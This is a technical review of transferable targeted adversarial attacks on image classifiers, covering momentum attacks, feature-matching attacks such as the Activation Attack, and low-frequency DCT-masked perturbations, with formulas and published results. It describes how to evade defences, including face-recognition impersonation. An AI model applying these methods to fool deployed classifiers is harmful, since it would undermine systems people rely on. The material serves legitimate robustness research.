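# Transferable targeted attacks that perturb deep features or low image frequencies

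## What a transferable targeted attack is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a photograph one class from a fixed list. The list usually comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes such as bulldog, parachute and fire truck. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can compute a harmful alteration directly. Otherwise, the attacker can compute one on a different classifier and use it against the original. Alterations made for one classifier often work on others, a property researchers call transferability.

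A targeted attack alters an image so that a classifier outputs a class the attacker chose beforehand. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, such as labeling a bulldog as a cat. A transferable targeted attack has to produce the chosen class on a model the attacker has never seen. Since 2016, researchers have tried two approaches, among others, to make such attacks work. One changes what the network computes in its intermediate layers, and the other controls how finely the alteration varies from pixel to pixel.

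### The threat model

The attacker holds one model, called the surrogate, and attacks an unseen model, called the victim. (Many papers call the victim the "target model", which is easy to confuse with the target class.) The threat model in *Defense That Attacks* (2025) is typical. The attacker knows the surrogate's architecture, parameters and gradients but not the victim's parameters or gradients, and sends the victim no queries while computing the attack. This last condition separates transfer attacks from query attacks, which adjust the image based on the victim's outputs.

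The attacker usually knows the task. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the surrogate and victim were both trained on ImageNet, and most experiments in the field share that assumption, which favours the attacker. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) also tested Clarifai, a commercial service with unknown training data and its own set of labels. Of the targeted images computed on a single surrogate, 2% received a label that the researchers judged close in meaning to the target.

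In symbols, let $x$ be an image with correct class $y$, and let $y^*$ be the target class. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$, one number for each pixel value, such that the victim assigns $x+\delta$ to $y^*$ while

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The left side is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The budget is commonly 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, so a pixel value of 100 may end up anywhere between 84 and 116. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) use this setting for their benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. Some experiments, especially older targeted ones, use other budgets. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) allowed 32 for targeted attacks because they considered such attacks much harder. Liu and colleagues set no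 maximum and reported a root-mean-square change of about 23. A budget of 16 would limit that figure to at most 16, so their perturbations were larger than the common setting allows.

### Two measures of success

The targeted success rate is the share of altered images that the victim assigns to the target class. The error rate is the share that it misclassifies in any way. Papers often report both for the same targeted attack, and the two can differ widely. When Inkawhich and colleagues ran a standard targeted attack on the network DenseNet-121 and tested the images on the victim, VGG19, it misclassified 48.6% of them but assigned only 1.4% to the target class.

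An attack's success rate also depends on which images are counted. Inkawhich and colleagues count only images that both models classified correctly before the attack, so that ordinary mistakes are not counted as successes. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a "fooling rate" that counts only altered images that already fool the surrogate. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images, 500 reach the target class on the surrogate, and 50 of those also reach it on the victim. The attack scores 5% by the first method and 10% by the second.

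The formula for "attack success rate" that Wang and colleagues print counts any misclassification, but their targeted results can hardly follow it. One defended network in their benchmark misclassifies about 40% of images under even the weakest untargeted attacks, yet the reported success rate against it is 0.2% or less for every targeted loss function they compare, which only makes sense as a targeted success rate.

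### The momentum attack

Most methods in this field build on the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) or are compared with it. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* and used it to win both attack contests at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference.

The attack starts from the clean image and changes it in small steps. At each step the attacker computes a loss $J(x_t, y^*)$ on the surrogate, normally the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gives the target class. A lower loss means that the surrogate is closer to the answer the attacker wants. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ holds one number per pixel value and gives the direction in which the loss would rise. The targeted update is

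$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y^*)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y^*) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

Here $g$ is a running sum of past gradients, $\mu$ sets how much of that sum carries over to the next step, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts the gradients of different steps on the same scale. Dong and colleagues used $\mu = 1$, ten steps and $\alpha = 16/10 = 1.6$ for a budget of 16.

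For example, suppose an image of four pixels has a running sum of (0.4, −0.2, 0.1, −0.3) after the first step, and the surrogate's next gradient is (0.02, −0.01, 0.005, 0.005). The gradient's absolute values add up to 0.04. Dividing by that total gives a scaled gradient of (0.5, −0.25, 0.125, 0.125), which brings the running sum to (0.9, −0.45, 0.225, −0.175). The attack keeps only the signs of this sum (+, −, +, −) and subtracts 1.6 times each, so it lowers the first and third pixels by 1.6 and raises the other two by 1.6, however weak their gradients. The new gradient alone would have lowered the fourth pixel, but the earlier gradient outweighed it.

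Ten steps of 1.6 are just enough to reach the budget. Longer attacks must also clip each pixel back into the permitted range. Targeted attacks now tend to be long because they keep improving for hundreds of steps. Wang and colleagues use 300 steps for targeted attacks and ten for untargeted ones.

The running sum, or momentum, is meant to help the attack transfer. Dong and colleagues argued that an attack without it settles into local optima specific to the surrogate, much as a model can overfit its training data. In their untargeted tests, with the network Inception v3 as the surrogate and its successor Inception v4 as the victim, a single large step fooled the victim on 28.2% of images, ten steps without momentum on 22.8%, and ten steps with momentum on 48.8%.

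### Why the target class is hard to transfer

With 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any of the 999 wrong classes, while a targeted attack needs one particular class. Liu and colleagues measured how this affects transfer using five networks and 100 images, with target classes far in meaning from the correct ones. The surrogate assigned their targeted images to the target class every time, but the other four networks did so in only 0 to 4% of cases. Untargeted images from the same type of attack fooled the other networks in 61 to 95% of cases.

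Part of the reason seems to be geometric. Liu and colleagues plotted the class that each of five networks predicted across a plane through one photograph, spanned by the gradient of one network (VGG-16) and a random direction. The border around the correct class lay in nearly the same place for all five networks, so a perturbation that crosses it on one will probably cross it on the others. Farther out, the networks disagreed about which class came next. No network predicted more than 21 of the 1,000 classes anywhere in the plane, so most targets could not be reached within it. This is weak evidence because it comes from one plane through one photograph, but it fits the success rates. Across more images, they also found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles, so the direction that leads to the target class on the surrogate is a poor guide to the direction that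 leads there on the victim.

One remedy is to use several surrogates at once. When Liu and colleagues computed each perturbation on four networks together, a fifth network, the victim, assigned 11 to 46% of the images to the target class, at a larger root-mean-square change of about 30. Dong and colleagues used six surrogates and a budget of 48, three times the usual one. Their success rate was 11.4 to 17.6% on normally trained victims and below 1% on victims whose training had included adversarial examples. Later methods, including several that use the network's internal features, achieved targeted transfer from a single ImageNet surrogate, which Dong and colleagues had considered impossible.

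### Feature maps

A convolutional network, the kind that most of these attacks use as a surrogate, processes an image in layers. Each layer slides a set of small learned filters over the previous layer's output and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network whose first layer applies 96 filters to an image of 224 by 224 pixels and, after pooling, produces 96 grids of 55 by 55 numbers. Those 290,400 numbers are the layer's feature map. The feature map that layer $l$ computes from image $x$ is usually written $f_l(x)$. The last layer produces the logits, one score per class, which the network then converts into probabilities.

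Zeiler and Fergus projected strong filter responses back into pixels to see what had caused them. Filters in the second layer responded to corners and edges, and those in the third to textures such as mesh. Some filters in the fourth layer responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and some in the fifth to whole objects in varying poses.

Early features also look much the same from one network to the next. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, tested how general each layer is. They split the ImageNet classes into two halves, trained an eight-layer network on one half, froze its first few layers and trained new upper layers on the other half. The first two layers served the new classes almost as well as the old ones, but accuracy dropped clearly once four or more layers were frozen. In the middle layers, most of the drop came from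 separating neighbouring layers that had learned to work together, rather than from features being too specialised. This loss also appeared when the classes stayed the same.

These experiments moved features between tasks using a fixed architecture, whereas an attacker moves between models that perform the same task. Attack researchers hypothesized that the idea also applies across models. *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (2018) proposes that different models compute similar features up to some layer and then diverge, and that the best layer to attack is the last one before they diverge. A targeted attack needs a layer deep enough to represent the target class but early enough that the victim model represents the class in a similar way.

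### Feature losses and feature mixing

The momentum attack described above is an output-layer attack because its loss depends only on the surrogate's final scores. There are two quite different ways to use feature maps in it.

A feature loss replaces or supplements $J$ with a quantity computed at an intermediate layer. For example, the attack in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, 2019) moves an image's features at one layer towards those of a chosen image of the target class. If the loss uses only that layer, the layers above it do not affect the perturbation. The update rule can stay the same, but it uses the gradient of the new loss.

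Feature mixing can leave the loss at the output and interfere with the computation on the way there. The method Clean Feature Mixup, from *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023), stores feature maps of unaltered images and randomly mixes them into the surrogate's own during the attack. Schematically, a layer passes on

$$(1-\beta)\, f_l(x+\delta) + \beta\, f_l(z)$$

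in place of $f_l(x+\delta)$, where $z$ is a clean image and $\beta$ a random weight. The perturbation has to reach the target class in spite of this disturbance, so it cannot rely on a few features that happen to work on the surrogate. The victim later receives the finished image and mixes nothing.

A feature loss therefore changes the attack's objective, while mixing changes the conditions under which the attack must meet it. An attacker can use both. The review by Wang and colleagues puts both under "advanced objective function", which hides this difference.

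### Frequencies and the discrete cosine transform

The budget limits how far each pixel may move but places no limit on how the moves are arranged. Two perturbations of equal height can be a smooth shift in brightness and a fine checkerboard. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) puts a number on this difference by writing a row of pixels as a sum of cosine waves. For $N$ pixel values $\delta_0, \dots, \delta_{N-1}$ the coefficients are

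$$v_k = c_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \delta_n \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi(2n+1)k}{2N}\right), \qquad c_0=\sqrt{1/N},\quad c_k=\sqrt{2/N}\ \text{ for } k\ge 1.$$

The coefficient $v_0$ measures the constant part, and coefficients with higher $k$ measure faster variation. With this scaling, the squares of the coefficients have the same sum, called the energy, as the squares of the pixel changes. The inverse transform recovers the pixels exactly.

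| Perturbation of four pixels | Largest change | DCT coefficients | Energy in the two lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 8, 8, 8) | 8 | (16, 0, 0, 0) | 100% |
| (8, −8, 8, −8) | 8 | about (0, 6.1, 0, 14.8) | about 15% |

A low-pass filter keeps the low-frequency coefficients and sets the rest to zero. If it keeps the lowest two in this example, the constant perturbation is unchanged, and the alternating one loses about 85% of its energy and becomes roughly (4, 1.7, −1.7, −4), with a peak half as high as before. Images need the two-dimensional version of the transform, which has one coefficient for each pair of vertical and horizontal frequencies and is applied to each colour channel separately. In one setting, Sharma and colleagues kept a block of 128 by 128 low-frequency coefficients for images 299 pixels wide, about 18% of the total.

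The effect of such a filter depends on where the attacker applies it. Sharma and colleagues filter the perturbation $\delta$. They transform it, mask the unwanted coefficients, transform it back and add the result to the unfiltered photograph, which keeps all its fine detail.

Others filter the gradient. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) describes a version in which a kernel $W$ first averages the gradient over neighbouring pixels, so the step becomes $x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(W * \nabla_x J)$. This favours low frequencies but doesn't guarantee them, because taking the sign afterwards restores sharp edges. Suppose the smoothed gradient is (4, 1.7, −1.7, −4). Its signs are (+, +, −, −), and a perturbation of (8, 8, −8, −8) has coefficients of about (0, 14.8, 0, −6.1), so about 15% of the energy is back above the cut-off.

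Filtering the whole image removes fine detail from both the photograph and the perturbation. Defenders do something similar when they smooth every image before classifying it, as one of the leading defences in the 2017 competition did with a median filter. Such smoothing removes most of an alternating perturbation but leaves most of one that varies slowly across the image.

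## Copying the features of one target image, 2016 to 2019

The earliest attacks on intermediate features came from studies of single networks, in which transfer was a side question. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, asked whether a small change to one photograph could give it the features of a completely different one. They took a source image $x$ and a "guide" image $z$, usually from another class, and looked for the perturbation that minimises

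$$\lVert f_l(x+\delta) - f_l(z) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty < 10 .$$

The quantity on the left is the squared Euclidean distance between two feature maps, which is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding values. The formula does not use either image's class.

On Caffenet, a network trained on ImageNet, Sabour and colleagues altered images to match the guide's 4,096 feature values in the layer just before the class scores. The network assigned the guide's class to 95 of 100 altered images, and on other networks the share was 97 to 100%. The distance to the guide at the matched layer fell on average to 12% of its original value. When they targeted the second convolutional layer instead, it fell only to 66%, so the same budget moves deep features much closer to the guide's than shallow ones.

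They also found that feature matching changes a network's computation more than an attack on the label does. In Caffenet's fifth convolutional layer, the units active for the altered image overlapped by 33% with those active for the source image, compared with 70% after an attack on the label. An image that resembles the target class in many of its features, rather than only in the final scores, might also fool other networks.

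The attack transferred only in the untargeted sense. Other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images on average, but usually not as the guide's class. This agrees with the targeted transfer rates of 0 to 4% that Liu and colleagues measured soon afterwards for output-layer attacks. Sabour and colleagues also repeated the attack on versions of Caffenet with random, untrained weights, and with one kind of random weights they got just as close to the guide at the deepest layer. The attack can therefore match features even in a network that has learned nothing, which may explain why a close match on one network does not guarantee a close match on another.

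Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017) applied the idea to face recognition in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*. Many face recognition systems store a template of deep features for each person and accept a new photograph if its features are close enough to the template. Against such a system, a feature loss attacks the decision itself. Rozsa and colleagues replaced the slow optimiser of the earlier work with small gradient steps. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining image classifiers and face recognition that still uses the method, gives the step as

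$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\, \frac{\nabla_x J}{\max |\nabla_x J|} ,$$

where $J$ is the distance to the chosen features and $\eta$ a small step size. Unlike the momentum attack, this rule keeps the relative size of each pixel's gradient. A gradient of (0.02, −0.01, 0.005, 0.005) becomes (1, −0.5, 0.25, 0.25), whereas a sign step would move all four pixels by the same amount.

The researchers altered photographs of 12 people to impersonate each of the more than 2,600 identities that the VGG Face network could recognize. They succeeded for over 98% of identities when the network classified the face directly, and for all of them when the system compared features. They tested only VGG Face and assumed that the results would carry over to other architectures. In an earlier paper, *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016), the same three researchers had found that adversarial examples transfer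 mostly between networks of similar structure.

### The Activation Attack

In 2019, Inkawhich and colleagues turned feature matching into a transfer attack, which they called the Activation Attack. The attacker picks a layer $l$ of the surrogate and a photograph $z$ of the target class, and lowers the distance

$$J_{AA} = \lVert f_l(x+\delta) - f_l(z) \rVert_2 .$$

$J_{AA}$ is the earlier objective without the square. The perturbation comes from ten steps of the momentum attack, with $J_{AA}$ in place of the cross-entropy.

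The attacker also needs a rule for choosing $z$. Inkawhich and colleagues kept a library of randomly chosen photographs, 100 per class for one dataset and 20 per class for ImageNet. For each source image, they drew a target class at random and took the photograph from that class whose features at layer $l$ were *furthest* from the source's. The most distant of 20 photographs may well be atypical of its class.

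The attack rests on three assumptions, which Inkawhich and colleagues set out in advance:

- Moving the features changes the classification, and the small pixel changes that the budget permits can bring the features close enough to $z$ to fall within the target class.
- Deep layers of different models have learned similar features, so that disturbing a feature in the surrogate disturbs the same feature in the victim.
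- The classes are laid out similarly in both models, so that the direction from the source image to the target class in the surrogate's features is roughly the right direction in the victim's.

The last of these requires the most of the victim model, and the evidence for it in 2019 was indirect. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) had measured how far an input must move in a given direction before each of two models changes its answer. For most pairs of models, the two decision boundaries were closer to each other than to the input, even in random directions. But the data were handwritten digits and malware records, and the attacks were untargeted, so the result describes where the correct class ends but not which class lies on the other side.

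### Results with ten classes and with a thousand

Inkawhich and colleagues tested the attack mainly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and then on ImageNet. The budget in the main comparison was 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 18 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The victim network in every row below is ResNet-50.

| Surrogate and dataset | Attack | Targeted success on the surrogate | Error rate on the victim | Targeted success on the victim |
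|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | Momentum | 99.1% | 84.1% | 42.5% |
| | Activation | 99.8% | 91.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | Momentum | 91.4% | 76.2% | 37.7% |
| | Activation | 99.3% | 80.8% | 55.6% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | Momentum | 99.99% | 47.8% | 2.25% |
| | Activation | 20.1% | 80.6% | 2.57% |

On CIFAR-10, targeted success rises by 32.6 percentage points with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and by 17.9 with VGG19. More errors alone would not explain these gains. If the victim's errors, which occurred on 91.5% of the images, had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, only about 10% of the images would have been classified as the target. The comparison somewhat favours the new attack, because Inkawhich and colleagues tried many layers against the victim and the table shows the best one for each surrogate, while the momentum attack has no such setting to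 tune.

On ImageNet, the error rate rose by 33 percentage points and the targeted success rate by a third of a point. About 78% of the altered images were assigned to a class other than the correct one or the target, on both the surrogate and the victim. A large enough change to an image's features in almost any direction moves it out of its correct class, but reaching the target class requires a large enough change in a particular direction.

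Inkawhich and colleagues explain the low targeted figures mainly by the third assumption. Their ImageNet networks misclassified about 25% of ordinary test images, compared with 5 to 7% for the CIFAR-10 networks, and they argue that less accurate models agree less about how the classes are arranged. This may well be what limits the momentum attack, which almost always reached the target on the surrogate but almost never did on the victim. It cannot fully explain the results of the Activation Attack, which failed on its own surrogate four times out of five. The paper's supplement reports this figure and suggests a different cause: the attack moves towards a single example, and with ten steps and a fixed budget it does not get close enough to land in the right class, because ImageNet has a much larger feature space and many more classes.

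Another result in the main paper supports the second explanation. Of the images that reached the target class on the surrogate, 8.6% also reached it on the victim, almost four times the momentum attack's rate of 2.25%. These images may have been the easy cases, and 8.6% is still low, but the figures suggest that much of the attack's difficulty on ImageNet was in reaching the target class on the surrogate.

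A single photograph represents its class poorly because its feature map also records details unrelated to the class. A photograph of a fire truck also shows a street, a camera angle and lighting, and Euclidean distance weights every difference by its size alone. Suppose a layer had only two features, with the source image at (0, 0) and the target photograph at (8, 6), and suppose the network assigned the target class wherever the first feature exceeded 4.5. The second feature might reflect the street. An attack that covers half the distance to the photograph moves 5 units and stops at (4, 3), outside the class. Moving 5 units along the first feature alone would reach (5, 0), inside the class. The wasted movement would not matter if the attack could cover the whole distance, since the photograph itself lies within the class, and on CIFAR-10 the attack apparently came close enough to the target's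 features to succeed.

Inkawhich and colleagues found that none of the layers they examined in the ImageNet network separated the classes well, so the features around a single photograph may not belong to a large region of its class. They proposed aiming at the average of many target-class feature maps instead. In the example above, averaging over fire trucks on different streets would shrink the second coordinate and leave the first. The Feature Distribution Attack of 2020 used small networks trained to recognise a class from its features, and later work matched summary statistics of feature maps.

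### Which layer to attack

The choice of layer made a large difference, and the best layer varied with the architecture and the training data. Inkawhich and colleagues numbered DenseNet-121's layers from 0 to 22, where 22 is the logits, and ran the attack from each. On CIFAR-10, attacks from the late layers transferred best, and layer 21 was the strongest. In VGG19, numbered from 0 to 14, the best was layer 6, near the middle. On ImageNet, attacks from DenseNet-121's early and middle layers transferred better, and layer 7 was the strongest.

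Changing the victim, by contrast, hardly affected how success varied with layer depth. For each of the two CIFAR-10 surrogates, the curves of success against depth had the same shape for both victims tested. An attacker can therefore find the best layer without querying the real victim, by testing the attack on a second model of their own. The 2019 ImageNet experiments had only one victim, but Inkawhich and colleagues saw the same pattern on ImageNet in 2020 with their later attack and three networks.

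To explain why some layers work better, they measured the angles between the feature maps of different images. In a layer that separates the classes well, these angles are small for images of the same class and large for images of different classes. DenseNet-121 separated the CIFAR-10 classes only in its later layers, while VGG19 did so earlier, which matches where the attack worked best. But the layer with the largest difference between same-class and different-class angles was not always the best one to attack.

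The second clue was how far the altered images had moved, measured both in pixels and along the two directions in which the clean images vary most (their first two principal components). The layers that transferred well tended to produce images that had moved further along those two directions but less far overall. On ImageNet, the images from layers 10 to 15 had moved furthest along them. These layers are earlier than those on CIFAR-10, which roughly matches the shift towards earlier layers. Inkawhich and colleagues wrote that none of this was conclusive. Both patterns are correlations across the layers of a few networks, and neither identifies a single layer.

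Inkawhich and colleagues also used the patterns on a third dataset, SVHN, which consists of photographed digits. They picked promising layers with the two measurements instead of trying every layer against a victim, which removes most of the advantage that the CIFAR-10 figures had. For DenseNet-121 and VGG19, they chose a layer before attacking any victim. For MobileNetV2, a smaller network not used to find the patterns, two layers looked equally promising, so they tried both against ResNet-50, found almost no difference and kept one. They attacked five victims from each of the three surrogates, and the Activation Attack had the highest targeted success in all 15 pairings. Its average lead over the momentum attack was about 10 points with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, 13 with VGG19 and 15 with MobileNetV2.

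The Activation Attack's lead with VGG19 is partly due to a weak baseline. The momentum attack did worse there than projected gradient descent, an iterative attack that starts from a random point near the image and uses no momentum. The Activation Attack beat projected gradient descent by only about 7 points. SVHN also has just ten classes, and its networks classify over 96% of ordinary images correctly, so the conditions were favourable, as they were with CIFAR-10. The researchers did not try every layer, so they could not tell whether the ones they chose were the best.

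## Restricting perturbations to low frequencies, 2018 to 2019

While the feature attacks of 2019 changed what the attacker optimises, several groups working around the same time mostly kept the usual objective and restricted the shape of the perturbation instead. Ordinary attacks tend to produce fine, noisy patterns. These groups expected smoother patterns, which consist mainly of low frequencies, to work better, though for different reasons. Many of their tests were untargeted.

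### A smaller space to search

In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) wanted to reduce the number of queries needed by attackers who cannot compute gradients. These attackers try random changes on the victim model and keep the ones that help. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, and most random directions in a space that large achieve nothing. Guo and colleagues therefore drew the random changes from only the lowest-frequency $rd$ by $rd$ DCT coefficients of an image $d$ pixels wide. JPEG compression works because most of a photograph's content is in its low frequencies, and they reasoned that classifiers would also be especially sensitive to changes in those frequencies.

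Tests with random noise supported the idea that harmful perturbations are common at low frequencies. On the network ResNet-50, noise of a given strength caused the most errors when $r$ was about 1/8, which leaves one coefficient in 64, and the fewest when it could use every frequency. A gradient attack restricted to $r = 1/8$ still fooled the network every time, but the mean squared change to the image was 2.5 times as large as without the restriction, so an attacker who has gradients can find smaller perturbations by using other frequencies. At $r = 1/32$, with 147 coefficients left, the attack succeeded on only 56% of images.

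Low-frequency noise greatly reduced the number of queries that query attacks needed. The boundary attack starts from an image that the victim already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original photograph. With low-frequency noise, its median fell from 4,020 queries to 1,128. The noise accounts for only part of that drop, because Guo and colleagues also fixed one of the step sizes, which halved the number of queries per step. Their targeted test, which used an attack that estimates gradients from random probes, better isolates the effect of the noise. Its median fell from 22,389 queries to 12,444. *Guessing Smart* (2018) also reports a more efficient boundary attack, using Perlin noise, a smooth random texture from computer graphics.

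### Smoothing for transfer

A transfer attacker sends no queries and needs a different reason to prefer smooth perturbations. Zhou, Hou and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, offered one in 2018. A network's own filters combine neighbouring pixels, so they tend to average out a fine pattern layer by layer before it can affect the output. Zhou and colleagues added a term to the attack's objective that favours patterns likely to survive this:

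$$\eta \sum_i \left| (w * \delta)_i \right| .$$

Here $w$ replaces each value of the perturbation with the average over its 3×3 pixel neighbourhood, and $\eta$ sets the weight of the term, which the attack tries to make large. In a single row of pixels, a constant perturbation of 8 stays at 8 after averaging over three adjacent pixels. A perturbation that alternates between 8 and −8 shrinks to about 2.7 in magnitude, which makes the term a third as large.

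Zhou and colleagues tested the term in untargeted attacks with a budget of 16, five steps and Inception v3 as the surrogate. Adding only this term to a basic iterative attack lowered the accuracy of all four adversarially trained victims (networks whose training had included adversarial examples). Against ordinary networks, it made the attack slightly weaker on Inception v4 and Inception-ResNet v2 but stronger on ResNet v2.

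Zhou and colleagues also used a feature loss, which pushes the image's feature maps away from their original values. It gave large gains against ordinary networks and small ones against adversarially trained networks, almost the reverse of the other kind of term. The two seemed to exploit different weaknesses.

The first large gain in targeted attacks came from the entry that won both attack tracks of the 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses, described in *CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018). The rules allowed a perturbation budget of 32 but so little computing time that a momentum attack on several surrogates could take only ten steps. The team blurred the gradient with a Gaussian filter before each step. In its tests, the surrogates were Inception v3 and four adversarially trained networks.

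The clearest test of transfer was NASNet, an ordinary network that was not among the surrogates. Blurring raised targeted success on NASNet from 0.12% to 29.6%, while success on Inception v3 stayed above 99%. Randomly resizing and padding the image before each gradient computation, in addition to blurring, raised success on NASNet to 45.9%. With blurring alone, the attack succeeded 62.9% and 45.3% of the time against the two leading defences of the 2017 contest, but both defences contained networks that the attacker was using as surrogates.

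The team wrote that the success of blurring was poorly understood. They also ran attacks of up to 1,000 steps, ignoring the time limit, but only with plain momentum or random resizing. Plain momentum reached only 0.52% on NASNet after 1,000 steps. Random resizing went from 0.86% at ten steps to 42.5% at 100 and 71.5% at 1,000. Blurring may have been a faster way to get a result that other methods reach with more steps, or it may have added something of its own. Telling which would require long runs that include blurring.

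### Four masks of equal size

Restricting a perturbation to low frequencies removes fine patterns and also gives the attacker fewer numbers to adjust. That smaller search could be faster or less likely to overfit the surrogate, regardless of which frequencies are kept. In 2019, Sharma and a new group of coauthors designed an experiment to separate the two effects.

They passed the perturbation through a mask:

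$$\mathrm{FreqMask}(\delta) = \mathrm{IDCT}\big(\mathrm{Mask}(\mathrm{DCT}(\delta))\big).$$

The mask multiplies each DCT coefficient by one or zero, and IDCT is the inverse transform. Otherwise, the attack was the momentum attack, using the gradient $\nabla_\delta J(x + \mathrm{FreqMask}(\delta), y^*)$ in the targeted case. Only the perturbation's permitted frequencies therefore affect the surrogate at each step, and the attacker also masks the finished perturbation.

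With the size setting $n = 128$, each mask keeps about $128^2/299^2$, or 18.3%, of the coefficients. The four masks differ only in which ones they keep:

- The low mask keeps the square block of the 128 lowest vertical and horizontal frequencies.
- The high mask keeps an L-shaped strip at the opposite edges of the grid, about 29 coefficients wide.
- The middle mask keeps an L-shaped band between roughly the 191st and 230th frequency, with equal numbers of coefficients removed on either side of it.
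- The random mask keeps about 29 rows and 29 columns chosen by chance, and the reported results average three such choices.

The low mask beat the other three in every setting, and those three generally did worse than no mask at all. The benefit thus came from the low frequencies themselves, since all four masks should have helped about equally if it came from the size of the search. Sharma and colleagues got the same trends when they replaced the low mask with a Gaussian blur of the perturbation, or shrank the perturbation and enlarged it again.

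### Defended and undefended victims

The low mask did not help in every case. According to RBC Borealis, the institute where the group worked, the researchers suspected that defences designed against fine patterns would be weak against smooth ones. They therefore tested an ordinary network, NASNet, and an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2. They also tested the Inception-ResNet behind each of the four best defences from the 2017 contest, which process the image before the network classifies it. The winning defence removes noise with a trained network. The other three resize and pad the image at random, apply changes such as rotation and zoom, or smooth it with a median filter.

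The table compares the unrestricted momentum attack to the low-mask attack at $n = 128$. Both took ten steps on 1,000 images. The budget was 16 for untargeted attacks and 32 for targeted ones, so the two columns of results come from different perturbations.

| Surrogate | Victim | Error rate, untargeted attack: unrestricted → low | Targeted success: unrestricted → low |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet | The same network | 98% → 98% | 64% → 64% |
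| Adversarially trained network | The same network | 96% → 94% | 42% → 56% |
| Adversarially trained network | The same network behind the winning defence | 33% → 94% | 0% → 56% |
| Three ordinary networks | NASNet | 70% → 65% | 6.8% → 7.3% |
| Three ordinary networks | Adversarially trained network | 18% → 46% | 0% → 1.7% |
| Three adversarially trained networks | A different adversarially trained network | 13% → 60% | 0% → 5% |
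| Three adversarially trained networks | NASNet | 19% → 62% | 0% → 10% |

When the attacker had white-box access to the victim, the mask made little difference for NASNet but raised targeted success against the adversarially trained network. It also made attacks on that network faster. A single untargeted step fooled it on 43% of images with the mask and 11% without. For NASNet, the mask lowered the single-step rate from 49% to 42%. Ten steps almost always fooled either network, with or without the mask.

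The winning defence gave no protection against smooth perturbations. An attacker who had the adversarially trained network and ignored the defence in front of it reached 56% targeted success, the same as without the defence. The median filter reduced this to 33%, and the two defences that move or resize the image reduced it to about 5 or 6%. The attacker had the victim's own network in all these tests, so they measure how well the defences work rather than how well the attack transfers.

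Restricting perturbations to low frequencies did not raise the error rate in transfer between ordinary networks, and it raised targeted success by only half a percentage point. Sharma and colleagues argue that ordinary networks share weaknesses at many frequencies, so removing most frequencies rules out useful perturbations. An adversarially trained network, in their view, has lost much of its weakness to fine patterns but little of its weakness to smooth ones, so it still shares the weakness to smooth patterns with other models.

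Targeted attacks still rarely transferred to defended victims. Sharma and colleagues tested four sets of surrogates against the adversarially trained network, alone and behind each of the four defences. Across these 20 pairs, the mask raised the average error rate from about 13% to 39% and average targeted success from 0.02% to 1.6%. The best single targeted result was 5.4%. The researchers concluded that low frequencies had not made targeted transfer to these victims succeed. The test was demanding, because the attack often missed the target class within its ten steps even on the surrogate.

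The low-frequency mask helps only when a defended model is involved, but the last row of the table shows that this model can be the surrogate rather than the victim. Low-frequency perturbations computed on three adversarially trained surrogates made NASNet, an ordinary network, predict the target class in 10% of cases, compared with none for unrestricted perturbations. This is the best targeted transfer rate in the experiment, slightly above the 7.3% from three ordinary surrogates.

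That also explains much of the apparent conflict with the contest entry. The 2018 team raised targeted success on the same kind of ordinary victim to 29.6% with five surrogates, four of them adversarially trained. The two experiments still differ in the number of surrogates and in what the attacker smoothed. Blurring the gradient leaves some high frequencies in the perturbation that the mask would remove.

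### Small images and visible patterns

Restricting perturbations to low frequencies never helped on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network with untargeted perturbations, using a budget of 8 and ten steps. Perturbations computed on the network itself fooled it on 54.6% of images using all frequencies, 46.4% using the lowest 16 by 16 coefficients and 26.5% using the lowest 4 by 4. Perturbations from another adversarially trained network of the same architecture fooled it on 38.1%, 28.8% and 20.0%, respectively. Those from an ordinary network fooled it on about 14% in all three cases, little more than its 12.9% error rate on unaltered images.

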